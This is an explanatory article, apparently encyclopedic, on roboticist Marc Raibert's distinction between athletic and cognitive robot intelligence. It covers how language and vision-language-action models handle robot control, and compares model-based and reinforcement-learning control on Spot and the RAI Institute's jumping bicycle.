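# Marc Raibert on embodied intelligence, large language models and robot learning

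## Raibert's two kinds of robot intelligence

Marc Raibert is an American roboticist who founded Boston Dynamics, which makes some of the best-known walking robots, and later the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), a research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In talks and interviews, mainly from 2023 to 2025, he has discussed what recent advances in artificial intelligence, including the language models behind chatbots, can do for robots that must move about and handle things. Such robots need what researchers call embodied intelligence. Raibert divides it into an athletic part, for controlling the body, and a cognitive part, for understanding a situation and making a plan. He thinks robots have made a lot of progress on the first but are still very poor at the second.

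Most of his own career has been on the athletic side. He was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980 to 1986 and at MIT from 1986 to 1995, according to Grzybowski's *Making the Future Happen with Marc Raibert*, and he ran his Leg Laboratory first at Carnegie Mellon and then at MIT. Its early machines hopped on a single leg. Raibert recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert* that the idea came from a conference talk about a six-legged robot that crept along with at least three feet always on the ground, as stable as a table. He thought this was wrong, because people and animals "bounce and fly", and decided to try the opposite. In 1992 he started Boston Dynamics, which began as a physics simulation company. BigDog, a four-legged load carrier with a gasoline engine, took the company's legged machines out of the laboratory and onto forest trails. Spot, a smaller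 electric quadruped, became a product, with about 1,500 in the field by the time of the podcast interview. Atlas is the company's humanoid robot.

### The athletic part and the cognitive part

Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that athletic intelligence includes mechanical design, real-time control and energetics, meaning how a body stores and uses energy. It also includes what people do with their hands. He illustrated this by playing with some small objects as he spoke, saying he could juggle them, turn them without looking, or take them out of a pocket and tell them apart by touch. He added that people have little idea how all that works.

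He gave TIME two more examples in 2023. One was wriggling to the back of a cluttered garage to fetch something, which people and animals can do and robots mostly can't. The other was immediately spotting his family from an overlook above a beach with about 300 people on it.

Raibert's usual example of cognitive intelligence is planning a trip to the airport. The traveller works backwards from the flight time, using many kinds of information, to catch the plane without wasting an hour at the gate. A factory inspection robot can already act differently depending on whether an object blocks a stairway, but it follows instructions an engineer wrote in advance for each case instead of putting together a plan as the traveller does.

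Raibert counts picking a face out of a crowd at the beach as athletic intelligence, though most people would call it a mental act. He offers no formal test for what belongs in each category, but his garage example suggests a reason. Someone squeezing past a stack of boxes sees a gap, shifts a hip, feels a box start to slide and looks again, all within a second or two. Sight and touch must keep up with the body's movements to be useful, so this kind of perception belongs to the same feedback loop as balance. Planning a trip to the airport can take five minutes because it doesn't require split-second physical responses.

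If the two kinds of intelligence differ in tempo, the boundary between them is bound to be imprecise, and some of Raibert's other remarks make it less clear. Both kinds involve planning. Spot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, works out where the feet will go over the next second or so and then recalculates a moment later. A somersault requires planning further ahead, since the robot must leave the ground with the right momentum and rotation to land on its feet. Moving around a room doesn't fit neatly into either kind. Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person can walk into an unfamiliar room and get about without any description of it. He gave this as an example of what intelligence is, namely understanding a situation that nobody has explained.

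BigDog shows that a robot can have some of these abilities without others. When the team tested it on a trail at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, the robot balanced itself and placed its own feet, while a skilled operator walking nearby did all the seeing. By the standard of the garage example, BigDog had only part of athletic intelligence. The two terms seem best read as working labels for what a robot builder has to supply, not as a theory of how minds are divided.

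### What a body can do without a computer

Raibert counts mechanical design as part of athletic intelligence because a body can do some of the work expected of a computer. In what engineers call passive dynamics, a mechanism started in the right way can carry out a whole motion by itself. Raibert's example is a walking machine by the engineer Tad McGeer, which Raibert tentatively dates to the mid or late 1980s. It had jointed legs, some springs and dampers, and no computer.

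It walked down a ramp. The leg on the ground acted as a stilt, so the body pivoted over the foot and tipped forward. Because the ramp sloped, the body finished each step a little lower than it began, so gravity added energy at every step. Meanwhile the rear leg swung forward like a pendulum, and its knee folded to keep the foot clear of the ramp, then unfolded in time for the landing. The impact absorbed some energy, the legs exchanged roles, and the cycle started again.

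What keeps such a machine from running away down the slope, or from petering out, is easiest to see in a simplified model. Put all the mass at the hip and let the legs always land with the same angle θ between them. Just before a landing the hip moves at right angles to the old supporting leg. Just afterwards it can move only at right angles to the new one, so it keeps a fraction cos θ of its speed and cos²θ of its kinetic energy. If K is the kinetic energy just before one landing and E is the energy that gravity adds during a step, the kinetic energy just before the next landing is

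K′ = K cos²θ + E

The walk is steady when K′ equals K, which happens at K = E / sin²θ. With the legs 30 degrees apart, each landing removes a quarter of the kinetic energy. A walker that is going too fast loses more than gravity gives back, and slows down. One that is going too slowly loses less and speeds up, provided it still has enough speed to get over the top of its supporting leg. Three quarters of any surplus survives each step, so after five steps less than a quarter of it is left. On a motorised robot, a controller would get the same result by measuring the speed and adjusting the motors. In McGeer's machine the geometry and the slope take care of it. (The real device also has to bring its free leg forward in time, which is where the proportions of the legs and the springs and dampers matter.)

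Raibert called the walker "essentially a mechanical computer". He concludes that the body helps produce motion rather than simply carrying out the brain's commands.

His own hopping machines were somewhere between McGeer's walker and a fully computer-driven robot. Gravity and a spring in the leg produced the bounce, as energy passed between the spring, the height of the hop and the speed. That left the computer with three fairly simple jobs. It estimated how high the machine was hopping and adjusted the energy it put in. It chose where to set the foot down relative to the centre of mass, much as a pole vaulter's body has to be in the right place when the pole sticks. It also kept the body upright by applying a torque between body and leg, which it could do only while the foot was on the ground, since a machine in mid-air has nothing to push against.

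In most robots today, Raibert told the Lex Fridman Podcast, the computer governs the motion, unlike in McGeer's passive walker. His old company moved in that direction too. BigDog had pogo-stick springs in its lower legs, but the engineers took them out in Spot. Raibert doesn't explain why the field went this way, but the passive walker's limits may explain it. Its proportions fix its gait and it needs a ramp, whereas a customer wants Spot to stop, turn and climb stairs. Still, Raibert thinks a good controller takes into account how the machine would move on its own. Otherwise the motors have to force every limb through every motion, which wastes energy and looks clumsy. He says bluntly that colleagues who believe robot hardware needs no more innovation are wrong.

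### "As dumb as toasters"

Raibert is harshly critical of robots' cognitive abilities. He told TIME that they are "as dumb as toasters, they're as dumb as doorknobs", and that they do what people tell them to do, usually only in a well-defined environment. Kirsner (2025) reports in *Marc Raibert on the Converging Fields of AI and Robotics* that he repeated the comparison on stage at a conference in October 2024. Raibert said there that builders had made huge progress on the physical robot and its real-time control, but that the machines did not understand the world around them in anything like a human way. According to Boston University's announcement of a talk he gave that September, *CISE/Hariri Distinguished Speaker Marc Raibert* (2024), robots' athletic skills are advancing "by leaps and bounds", but robots still lack the cognition that would make them easier to use, safer around people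 and more productive.

Raibert made this claim most strongly when Lex Fridman asked him about the open problems in athletic intelligence. He turned to whether robots earn back their cost, and said that the lack of the cognitive side "probably is the biggest barrier at the moment", even for robots that succeed physically. Spot, for example, can tour a plant every day, taking thermal readings, reading gauges and recording the sounds of the machinery. At the time of the interview, people still had to interpret the data, diagnose the problem and make the repair.

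The problem Raibert mentions most often is that robots understand so little that skilled people must spend a long time programming everything they do. He gives the example of a Boston Dynamics video in which Atlas bounds up three big steps. The robot needed 109 attempts over about six weeks, with engineers reprogramming it along the way, before it could do this with a high rate of success. This was one behaviour on one robot, programmed by one of the best teams in the field, and a factory with a new task every month could hardly put that much work into each one. Raibert would like robots to pick up a job as a new employee does, and one of his institute's projects aims to build robots that learn by watching a person work.

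Raibert's own evidence on whether cognition is the main thing robots lack is more mixed than his slogan suggests. He says robotics has worked on manipulation for 50 years and is nowhere near human level. He likes to cite his friend Matt Mason, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, who analysed a film of the television cook Julia Child. As Raibert remembers it, Mason found about 40 different ways of handling things, such as nudging, rolling and flattening with a knife. None of them was grasping, which is what robot hands have mostly been designed to do. Raibert's definition of athletic intelligence covers all these skills, and a robot without them could plan a dinner perfectly but still be unable to cook it.

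Robots can need expert operators because their athletic abilities are limited, not only because they lack cognition. Getting BigDog up the trail at Quantico took years of work and a very skilled operator. When the team returned later with an electric precursor of Spot, a complete amateur could drive it up and down the trail on the first try, which Raibert credits to better controls.

His diagnosis is therefore convincing for a machine like Spot, which already walks well and mostly has to walk somewhere and look at something. It fits much less well for a robot that has to use its hands, because that robot lacks both kinds of intelligence. Raibert speaks from long experience but offers no measurements, and by then he was running a laboratory meant to supply the kind he said was missing.

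### The RAI Institute

On 12 August 2022, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group (2022) and Boston Dynamics announced that laboratory, a new research institute under Raibert, and promised it an initial investment of more than $400 million. Hyundai had bought control of Boston Dynamics from the Japanese investor SoftBank the year before (SoftBank Group, *Hyundai Motor Group Completes Acquisition of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank*, 2021). The institute was to work on cognitive AI, athletic AI, "organic hardware design", and ethics and policy. The announcement listed hardware separately, although Raibert elsewhere counts mechanical design as part of athletic intelligence.

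Raibert set up the institute to be unlike a company. He told the conference audience in 2024 that it would never have revenues as long as he ran it, because work on products demands a kind of focus that he considers almost the opposite of looking for the next big thing. Kirsner also quotes him as saying that a robot that could examine and then repair itself was a goal for five, eight or ten years out. To check progress toward such distant goals, Raibert wants a tangible result at least once a year, even if it solves only a simplified version of the problem. The staff bought a fleet of Spots, a couple of four-legged ANYmal robots and a number of robot arms, and started with those instead of waiting to build their own machines.

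The main office is in Kendall Square, Cambridge. A second opened in Zurich under Marco Hutter, a robot-learning specialist who kept a half-time post at the university ETH Zurich. The RAI Institute's *Shaping the future of robotics* mentions both offices. In it, Raibert writes that robots must become "more like people": smarter, more agile and dexterous, and easier to use. The Zurich staff celebrated the opening of a new centre in September 2025 (RAI Institute, 2025).

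Hyundai launched the laboratory as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, noting in a footnote that the name might change. It then became The AI Institute, and by February 2025, when it announced joint work with Boston Dynamics on Atlas (RAI Institute, 2025), it was called the Robotics and AI Institute.

In 2026 Raibert's two organisations also came under separate owners. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reported in July that Hyundai would buy SoftBank's remaining 9.65 percent of the company. By 24 November SoftBank had completed its purchase of the institute from Hyundai, according to Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the trade publication The Robot Report. The parties did not disclose the price, and SoftBank declined to comment. An earlier summary on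 the same site, also drawn from The Robot Report, cites several sources for the claim that the founding money had run out. It remains unclear whether the institute will keep its independence and its research priorities under SoftBank.

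## What language models can and cannot give a robot

In February 2024, Lex Fridman asked Raibert on the Lex Fridman Podcast how big a part machine learning played in his new institute's work. Raibert replied that there had been huge optimism since ChatGPT and that a lot could be done. But he said physical work with robots was a little different from language because "the tokens don't exist", adding that "pixel values aren't like words".

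He didn't elaborate, and the remark raises two separate problems. Images and movements may come in the wrong form for a language model, and nobody has a collection of robot data comparable to the text on the internet. Engineers have largely solved the first problem, at least for robot arms, but the shortage of data is still serious.

### What a token does

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the words "she put the kettle on the", it assigns a probability to every token on a fixed list, a high one to "stove" and a very low one to "Tuesday". During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers. To write a sentence, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

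Text suits this procedure well. People have already divided it into words, most of which carry some meaning, and the network learns to predict the next word, which is also what the user wants from it.

Raibert was right about the raw data, since a camera image is much less convenient to work with than text. An image 448 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 600,000 numbers. None of them means much alone, because the same shade of red could belong to an apple or a wall, and the shade changes when a cloud passes the window. Movement is awkward too, because distances and joint angles vary continuously instead of coming from a fixed list, as words do.

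### From pixels to movements

Google DeepMind had published one answer seven months before the interview. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a "vision-language-action model", a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

Such a model typically starts by cutting the image into small square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, the image above yields 1,024 patches of 588 numbers each. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. The language model's first step with text is to look up a vector for each token. The patch vectors have the same length as these token vectors, so the model receives images and text in the same form.

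Because the encoder has turned the image into vectors, the program can then put them in one sequence with an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl". In the network's layers, the vector for "apple" can take in information from the image patches that show one. The network has already learned from enormous numbers of web images and their descriptions, so two photographs of an apple can have similar effects even if hardly any of their pixel values match.

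RT-2 used the language model's own output to control the robot's movements. Each command specified a change in the hand's position along three axes, its rotation about three axes, the opening of the gripper, and whether to stop. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each continuous value into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, so the network could predict movements as it predicted words. If the hand can move 10 centimetres, each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, which is fine enough for picking up a drinks can. Because the network had learned from web data and robot data together, it could work out that a rock would serve as an improvised hammer, but its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data.

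This scheme needs many tokens a second when a robot has to move quickly. Sending seven values 50 times a second takes 350 tokens. The largest version of RT-2 produced between one and three commands a second, and a smaller version produced about five, or about 40 tokens a second.

Fast control also makes the tokens harder to learn from. Suppose a hand moves at 10 centimetres a second and each command gives its position within a 10-centimetre range. The hand travels about 51 bins between commands at five commands a second, but only about five bins at 50 a second. A network that repeats its last token is then nearly right, and training does little to improve it. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, demonstrated the problem by training a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they increased the number of points used to describe the same kind of curve from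 25 to 800, the errors grew until the network copied the first value.

They compressed the movement first, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. FAST rewrites each joint's path over one second as a sum of slow and fast waves. Arms move smoothly, so a few slow waves carry most of the information, and rounding turns most of the other values into zeros. A method that language models already use for text then merges common runs of numbers into single tokens. For a two-armed robot folding shirts, this cut the number of tokens per second of motion from 700 to 53. Models learned the task with the compressed tokens but made no progress with the plain bins.

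Even with compression, the model was too slow for some uses. It took about 750 milliseconds to produce a second of movement, while a similar model with continuous outputs took 100. *FASTer* (2025) later reduced the delay with a learned compressor and a network that generates tokens in blocks.

A model with continuous outputs needs no action tokens when it runs. It starts with random numbers for a whole stretch of motion and refines them over several passes into a usable movement. Physical Intelligence uses both methods in its π0.7 model. The main network learns by predicting FAST tokens, but a smaller network attached to it produces the movements, 50 steps at a time (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before switching to a newer plan, so most of the company's robots switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

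As a point about representation, Raibert's objection already had a workable answer for slow movements when he made it, and good answers for faster movements soon followed. These answers don't cover everything he calls athletic intelligence. Every arm in the π0.7 experiments had a simple gripper with two parallel jaws, which is far less dexterous than a hand that can juggle small objects or sort them in a pocket.

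### Where the experience comes from

People wrote most of the internet's text for their own reasons, and AI companies collected it afterwards. There is no similar record of people's joint angles and contact forces as they wash dishes. Collecting the robot demonstrations for RT-2 took 17 months with 13 robots in an office kitchen. Pertsch and colleagues later trained a model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is less time than a child spends awake by the age of three.

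Russ Tedrake, an MIT roboticist whose doctoral work grew out of Tad McGeer's passive walkers, thinks people exaggerate this shortage. He argues in Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026) that robots don't have to learn everything from robot data. He says that a current video generator, given a photograph of a robot, can make a pretty good film of it doing some dexterous task. The generator must therefore contain a lot of knowledge about how arms and objects move. It lacks a way to output commands instead of pictures, and robot data is needed only to build that "bridge".

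Tedrake would accept almost any data that helps, including simulation, first-person video and recordings of people operating robots remotely. He would keep the base model, because others have already spent huge sums on it. Being able to reuse such a model matters for a laboratory like the RAI Institute. Raibert told Fridman that competition felt much tougher on the cognitive side than on the physical side, because of the computing hardware and talent that cognitive work requires.

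A convincing video can show a hand closing a latch without showing how hard the hand pushed, which a robot needs to know. A video generator can also show the latch closing when the push would have failed in reality. The bridge Tedrake describes may therefore need to provide more information than his description suggests.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence who worked on both FAST and π0.7, puts more weight on robot experience. He says in The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine* that machine learning works at scale only if you scale the right thing. A car factory could record a million welds a month and still end up with only a robot that welds cars, which it already had. Levine compares data to an education programme, where variety matters more than volume.

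Levine would also start with robot data and add videos of people later. Someone who has used a salt shaker can watch a cook and note "add salt" without following every muscle. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which colleagues added human videos to a model that had learned from robots. With little robot data, the model represented human and robot actions quite differently, but with plenty of data from many kinds of robot, it grouped actions by task, whether a person or a robot performed them.

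The two men disagree less than this suggests. Levine's company builds π0.7 on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model from Google, so it doesn't start from nothing either. Levine also says he used to undervalue prior knowledge. In an early project at Google, a group of robot arms learned from scratch to grasp almost anything, but that skill didn't help much with learning more complex ones. The two still disagree mainly about whether videos of people should come before or after robot experience.

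One result in the π0.7 paper gives each of them some support. Ai and colleagues got a two-armed robot to fold a T-shirt although none of their folding data came from that robot. A separate image model, which had learned from web images and videos, generated a picture of the next stage of the fold, and π0.7 worked out how to reach it. The robot did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling it. The pictures drew on the kind of general knowledge Tedrake wants to exploit, but the folding skill came from other robots. (Both men have a commercial interest in the question, as Tedrake was launching a robotics company at the time of his interview.)

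### Strange rooms and unfamiliar objects

Physical Intelligence chose the tasks for its own demonstrations. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harsher test, run in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site an evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were there and wrote an instruction. Two AI systems then attempted it in turn, on the same robot with the same starting arrangement, and the evaluator scored them without knowing which was which. None of the systems had practised the task. The study made 5,699 of these comparisons between eight systems, five of them vision-language-action models.

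The systems completed 30.7 percent of the tasks that evaluators had rated easiest and 0.4 percent of the hardest. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the tasks by type, such as stacking, opening and closing, or handling cloth. No system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time on any type.

They also gave the vision-language-action models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks, which operators had recorded on the same robots and in the same places as the test. The best models then averaged between 82 and 94 percent on three arm set-ups, but no model ever completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid. The two parts of the study used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the arm results are hard to explain if representation is still the main obstacle. These models can express the right movements, but they mostly lack experience that carries over to a new place.

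Making the models bigger may not be enough. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models without further training and found that they generalised only to a limited extent and that larger ones weren't consistently better at it. This fits Levine's warning about scaling the wrong thing.

The results for the other three systems in the RoboColosseum study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, fit Raibert's remark less well. These are general-purpose models of the kind that power chatbots and coding assistants. In 901 direct comparisons with the specialised robot models, they got further with the task 394 times and less far 265 times, and the rest were ties. Claude and GPT-6 Astra were ahead on average, while Grok was behind. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) found something similar on a set of short tasks, where GPT-6 Astra came first with 73.2 percent. The model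 had no robot-specific training and received only ordinary camera images and the robot's own joint readings.

These models seem to work without a large store of robot movements. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it had to generate robot actions directly, and concludes that its skill doesn't come mainly from learned patterns of movement. In *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents, letting the model write code to work out where the robot should move helped a lot, while a menu of named skills added little. The model appears to be good at deciding where the hand should go next, and other software can turn that decision into joint movements.

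Better general models make better robot operators. *VIA* (2026) connected unmodified coding agents to robots, and the success rate of OpenAI's Codex rose from 38 to 73 to 100 percent with successively stronger models. Most tasks cost a few dollars per success, which is expensive for something as simple as moving a cup. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes such agents as a promising path to general-purpose robots, but finds that physical execution still limits them.

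Raibert's division of intelligence fits these findings better than his remark about tokens does. Language models supply much of the cognitive part using only words, code and pictures. They help much less with the fast exchange between touch and movement, and they still fail most of the time in unfamiliar places.

### Watch, understand, do

Raibert's own attempt to supply the missing cognition is a project called Watch Understand Do. A robot watches a person work, live or on video. Software divides the observation into acts, describes them, and matches each to one of the robot's skills. The robot then carries out the sequence. Raibert considers the division into acts a creative step, because nothing in the raw video marks where one act ends and the next begins.

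The institute began with simple bicycle repairs, such as fitting a seat, where the post slides into a tube in the frame and a latch holds it. The software might describe the job as picking up the seat, lining up the post, pushing it down and closing the latch. A robot can line up the post mainly by sight, but it needs feel to push it down, because a tilted post can jam and the video doesn't show the forces. The robot can therefore learn what to do next by watching without gaining the skill to do it. Raibert said that his team was developing the skills as well.

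A list of acts like this is a small vocabulary. In effect, the project would create the tokens that Raibert said didn't exist, with each one standing for an act instead of a patch of pixels. Physical Intelligence has arrived at something similar. π0.7 can use a short written step, such as "open the fridge door", between a broad instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and the robot's movements. A person or a second model supplies that step.

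The difference comes after that, when Watch Understand Do, as Raibert described it, looks for a skill to match each act. A robot with no skill for an unusual latch would be stuck. Brohan and colleagues had a related complaint that in earlier robots, where a language model chose from ready-made actions, the controllers that carried out those actions gained nothing from the model's wider knowledge. The weak effect of named skills in *JustRUA* is another reason for caution, although that study didn't test Raibert's system.

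*Zero-WAM* (2026) shows that a robot model can take a video of a person as its instruction. On seven simulated tasks absent from its training, it succeeded 46.95 percent of the time, compared with 17.45 percent for a leading model that also builds on video. This is progress towards what Raibert wants, but the model still failed more than half the time, even in simulation.

Fridman asked whether a robot could learn the bicycle job without an explicit model of a bicycle. Raibert thought it could, and gave the example of a person who gets around an unfamiliar room without a description of it. Robots usually cross a room by detecting obstacles, building a map and planning a path. Raibert wants robots to cope, as people do, with whatever their instructions leave out.

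Ai and colleagues tested part of this in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to π0.7. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row for jobs such as tidying up and wiping spills, and π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. The model used camera images and the robot's joint positions, and was not given a map of the room.

Another of the institute's projects, Inspect Diagnose Fix, requires more of a robot. Raibert's example is a technician who comes to repair a dishwasher. The owner knows only that it doesn't work, so the technician has to examine it, find the fault and fix it. No demonstration could cover every fault, and a robot would have to decide for itself what to look at. Language models should be most useful for the diagnosis, since manuals and repair forums contain so much of what people know about broken machines. The repair is harder, because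 it requires tools. In the RoboColosseum study, no system got past 13 percent on some task types, including tool use, so a robot may be able to identify a faulty pump long before it can replace one.

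## Model-based control, learned control and their combination

Engineers have two main ways to give a robot athletic intelligence. In model-based control, they write equations for how the body moves, and a computer uses them to plan. In learned control, a program learns to move by trial and error, mostly in simulation. Raibert became known for the first approach. In 2024 he predicted that the two would combine, and later work at his institute and at Boston Dynamics is a good test of that prediction.

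### Where to put the foot

Raibert's one-legged machines show how little calculation balance can require. Raibert and Brown (1984), in *Experiments in Balance With a 2D One-Legged Hopping Machine*, controlled height, speed and posture separately. This was enough for the machine to hop in place, run at a chosen speed and leap over obstacles. To control its speed, the computer only had to decide where the foot should land:

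x = vT/2 + k(v − v*)

Here x is the distance from the hip forward to the foot at landing, v is the machine's speed, v* is its target speed, T is the time the foot spends on the ground, and k is a gain that the engineer chooses.

The first term keeps the speed steady. While the foot is down, the body travels about vT, so a foot that lands half that distance ahead of the hip ends up half that distance behind it. The leg slows the body until the hip passes over the foot, then speeds it up by the same amount. The second term moves the foot away from this balanced position to correct the speed. Suppose the machine is moving at 2 m/s but should be moving at 1.5, with T = 0.2 seconds and k = 0.05 seconds. The first term is 0.2 metres and the second is 0.025, so the foot lands 0.225 metres ahead of the hip. The leg then brakes for longer than it pushes, and the machine slows down. If the desired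 speed were 2.5 m/s, the foot would land only 0.175 metres ahead and the machine would speed up.

Raibert (1984) reports in *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* that the same approach worked, with "surprisingly little additional complication", for a machine that could hop freely around an open floor. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group didn't optimise anything in those days and had only a sketch of a solution. He also mentioned a case that the rule doesn't cover, a robot running up stairs. The robot can't always put its foot where balance requires, because the edge of a step may be there, so it has to plan ahead and adjust its stride.

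### Planning during the motion

Model predictive control does this planning while the robot moves. The controller starts from an estimate of the robot's present state, s₀, which includes the position and speed of its body and joints. A physical model, f, predicts the next state from the current state and the motor commands, u. A cost, c, is a number that goes up when the robot does something its engineers want to avoid, such as drifting off course or leaning too far. The controller looks for the commands that give the lowest total

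J = c(s₀, u₀) + c(s₁, u₁) + … + c(sₙ, uₙ), where sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, uₖ)

without exceeding limits such as the strength of the motors. The stretch of time that the sum covers is the horizon, a second or so for Spot. The robot carries out only the beginning of the plan, then measures its state and plans again. If a foot has slipped in the meantime, the new plan takes that into account.

Spot had to choose a pattern of steps as well as the forces to apply. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Spot's controller worked out dozens of plans, each with a different pattern, in less than a millisecond, then used the one that scored best. On average, Spot went hundreds of hours between falls. But the planning used a lot of computing power, and when engineers changed the scoring to prevent one kind of fall, they risked causing others. The method also works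 only as well as its model. One customer's Spot had to climb over the rim of a container for spilled liquids, where the floor could be wet or greasy, and it's hard for a controller to predict a slip on grease it can't detect.

### Learning before the motion

Reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in the robot's state and gives out an action, a. Engineers write a reward, r, which scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average value of

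r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

over many trials. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the robot acts 50 times a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one.

The trials mostly take place in simulation, often with thousands of copies of the robot at once. At first the copies fall over. The algorithm makes an action slightly more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and slightly less likely if it led to less. It repeats this until the robot can do the task. The physical robot then only has to run the trained network, which takes much less computing than comparing dozens of plans.

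Designing the reward can be slow. A robot rewarded only for speed may learn to stamp its feet or skid, so engineers add a penalty for each unwanted behavior, retrain and test again. A policy may also fail on tasks or objects unlike those in its training.

Its other main weakness is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. Engineers often vary friction, weight and other properties between simulated trials so that the policy can cope with a range of conditions, but a wider range may make the policy less precise. They can also make the simulation more accurate, which requires some of the modelling that learning seemed to avoid.

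### Raibert's prediction and the 109 tries

In February 2024, Raibert told Fridman that the most impressive robot performances, including most of what the public had seen Atlas do, still came mainly from "traditional" controls (a word he disliked), such as model predictive control. He said Boston Dynamics had begun to do "really incredible" work with learning, and he expected "a mating of the two" with the advantages of both.

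The traditional approach could require a lot of labour. Atlas, for example, made 109 tries at climbing three big steps. Some failed for reasons unrelated to the steps, such as the robot collapsing as soon as it started, or something breaking and spraying oil. In others, the robot's perception was wrong, so it missed its target when it jumped. The team filmed every try, and Raibert said the process was really "robot learning", with people in the loop and data guiding the changes.

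He had a point, because the results of each trial helped improve the controller for later ones, as in reinforcement learning. But people had to work out what had gone wrong and rewrite the program, and over the six weeks they averaged fewer than three trials a day. Boston Dynamics trained a walking policy for Spot by running more than a million simulations, in which falls required no repairs.

### How Spot learned to run

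Spot's standard controller has a top speed of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk for a person. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a learned policy, and the robot ran at 5.2 m/s on an outdoor track. Fifty times a second, the network set a target angle for each of the 12 leg joints. A simple formula then calculated the torque for each joint, as if a spring were pulling the joint towards its target and a damper were slowing it.

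Their first policy reached only 3.7 m/s. On the physical robot, the motors produced less torque than in simulation, the legs swung forward more slowly, and the joints overshot their targets. The researchers suspected that the simulation had the wrong values for joint friction and the torque the motors could produce at each speed. They described these properties with eight numbers and tried to find better values.

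Miller and colleagues first recorded Spot carrying out four sequences of commands, five times each, and gave simulated robots the same commands. They compared the overall distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and policy actions rather than matching the runs moment by moment, because a tiny difference in one step soon puts two runs out of time with each other. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth. A search program ran for 100 rounds, testing ten sets of simulation values in each, to find the set that made the simulation most like the robot. A policy trained with those values reached the higher speed, in a trot that at times had all four feet off the ground.

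Some of the gap remained. At high speed a leg has to swing forward very quickly, and the robot had trouble producing enough torque for this under both the old and new policies. Miller and colleagues attributed this to limits on how the robot distributes electrical power, which their simulation left out. Raibert had already talked about the faster Spot at a conference in Rotterdam in autumn 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum report that Boston Dynamics quotes on its website.

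Spot more than tripled its speed with the same motors, so the standard controller had left much of the machine's ability unused. But that controller is part of a product that has to work reliably in factories, and the experiment doesn't show how fast Spot could run with a model-based controller designed for speed. Boston Dynamics' earlier WildCat, a quadruped with a go-kart engine, ran at 19 miles an hour, or about 8.5 m/s. The stronger evidence for learning is that the researchers achieved the improvement by fitting eight numbers and retraining the policy once, with only minor changes to the reward.

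### A bicycle that jumps

The RAI Institute's Ultra Mobility Vehicle is a harder test, because nobody had a good standard controller for it. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5-kilogram robot built around the frame of a child's bicycle. Most of its mass is in a "head" that motors can throw upwards or sideways, much as a trials cyclist uses their body. It can ride at 8 m/s and jump onto a table 1 metre high without a gyroscope or spinning wheel to keep it upright.

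Its hardware reflects Raibert's view that the body is part of athletic intelligence. The designers compared many mechanisms in simulation and put the heavy motors and battery at the top because extra weight there harmed the jump least. They left out the kind of spring that Raibert's hoppers relied on, explaining that springs help a robot jump but tend to improve one behaviour at the expense of most others.

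Reinforcement learning produced all the bicycle's controllers, with separate policies for driving, jumping, flipping, and riding or hopping on the back wheel. If a simulated bicycle exceeded a limit that protects the hardware, the trial ended at once and the bicycle earned no further reward. Some useful movements appeared without anyone designing them. To turn on the spot, for example, the robot repeatedly swings its head and quickly steps the front wheel sideways. It can also ride backwards, which is inherently unstable. Circuit Digest's *Advancing Robot Bikes with Reinforcement Learning* reports that standard model predictive control struggles with this, especially on uneven ground.

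In Raibert's earlier work at MIT, one of his graduate students, a former champion gymnast, used his knowledge of the sport to make a two-legged robot do a somersault. The robot had to pull in its legs to spin fast enough. The bicycle's front-flip policy also learned to tuck, but through reinforcement learning in simulation. It reached about 17 radians a second, or 2.7 turns a second.

In one test the bicycle jumped onto the table and dropped off the other side 15 times in a row. Its path varied most just after the drop, because hard impacts are difficult to simulate and measure. Cameras around the laboratory tracked the robot's position during these experiments, although it has also estimated its own position outdoors.

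### Learned behaviour on Atlas

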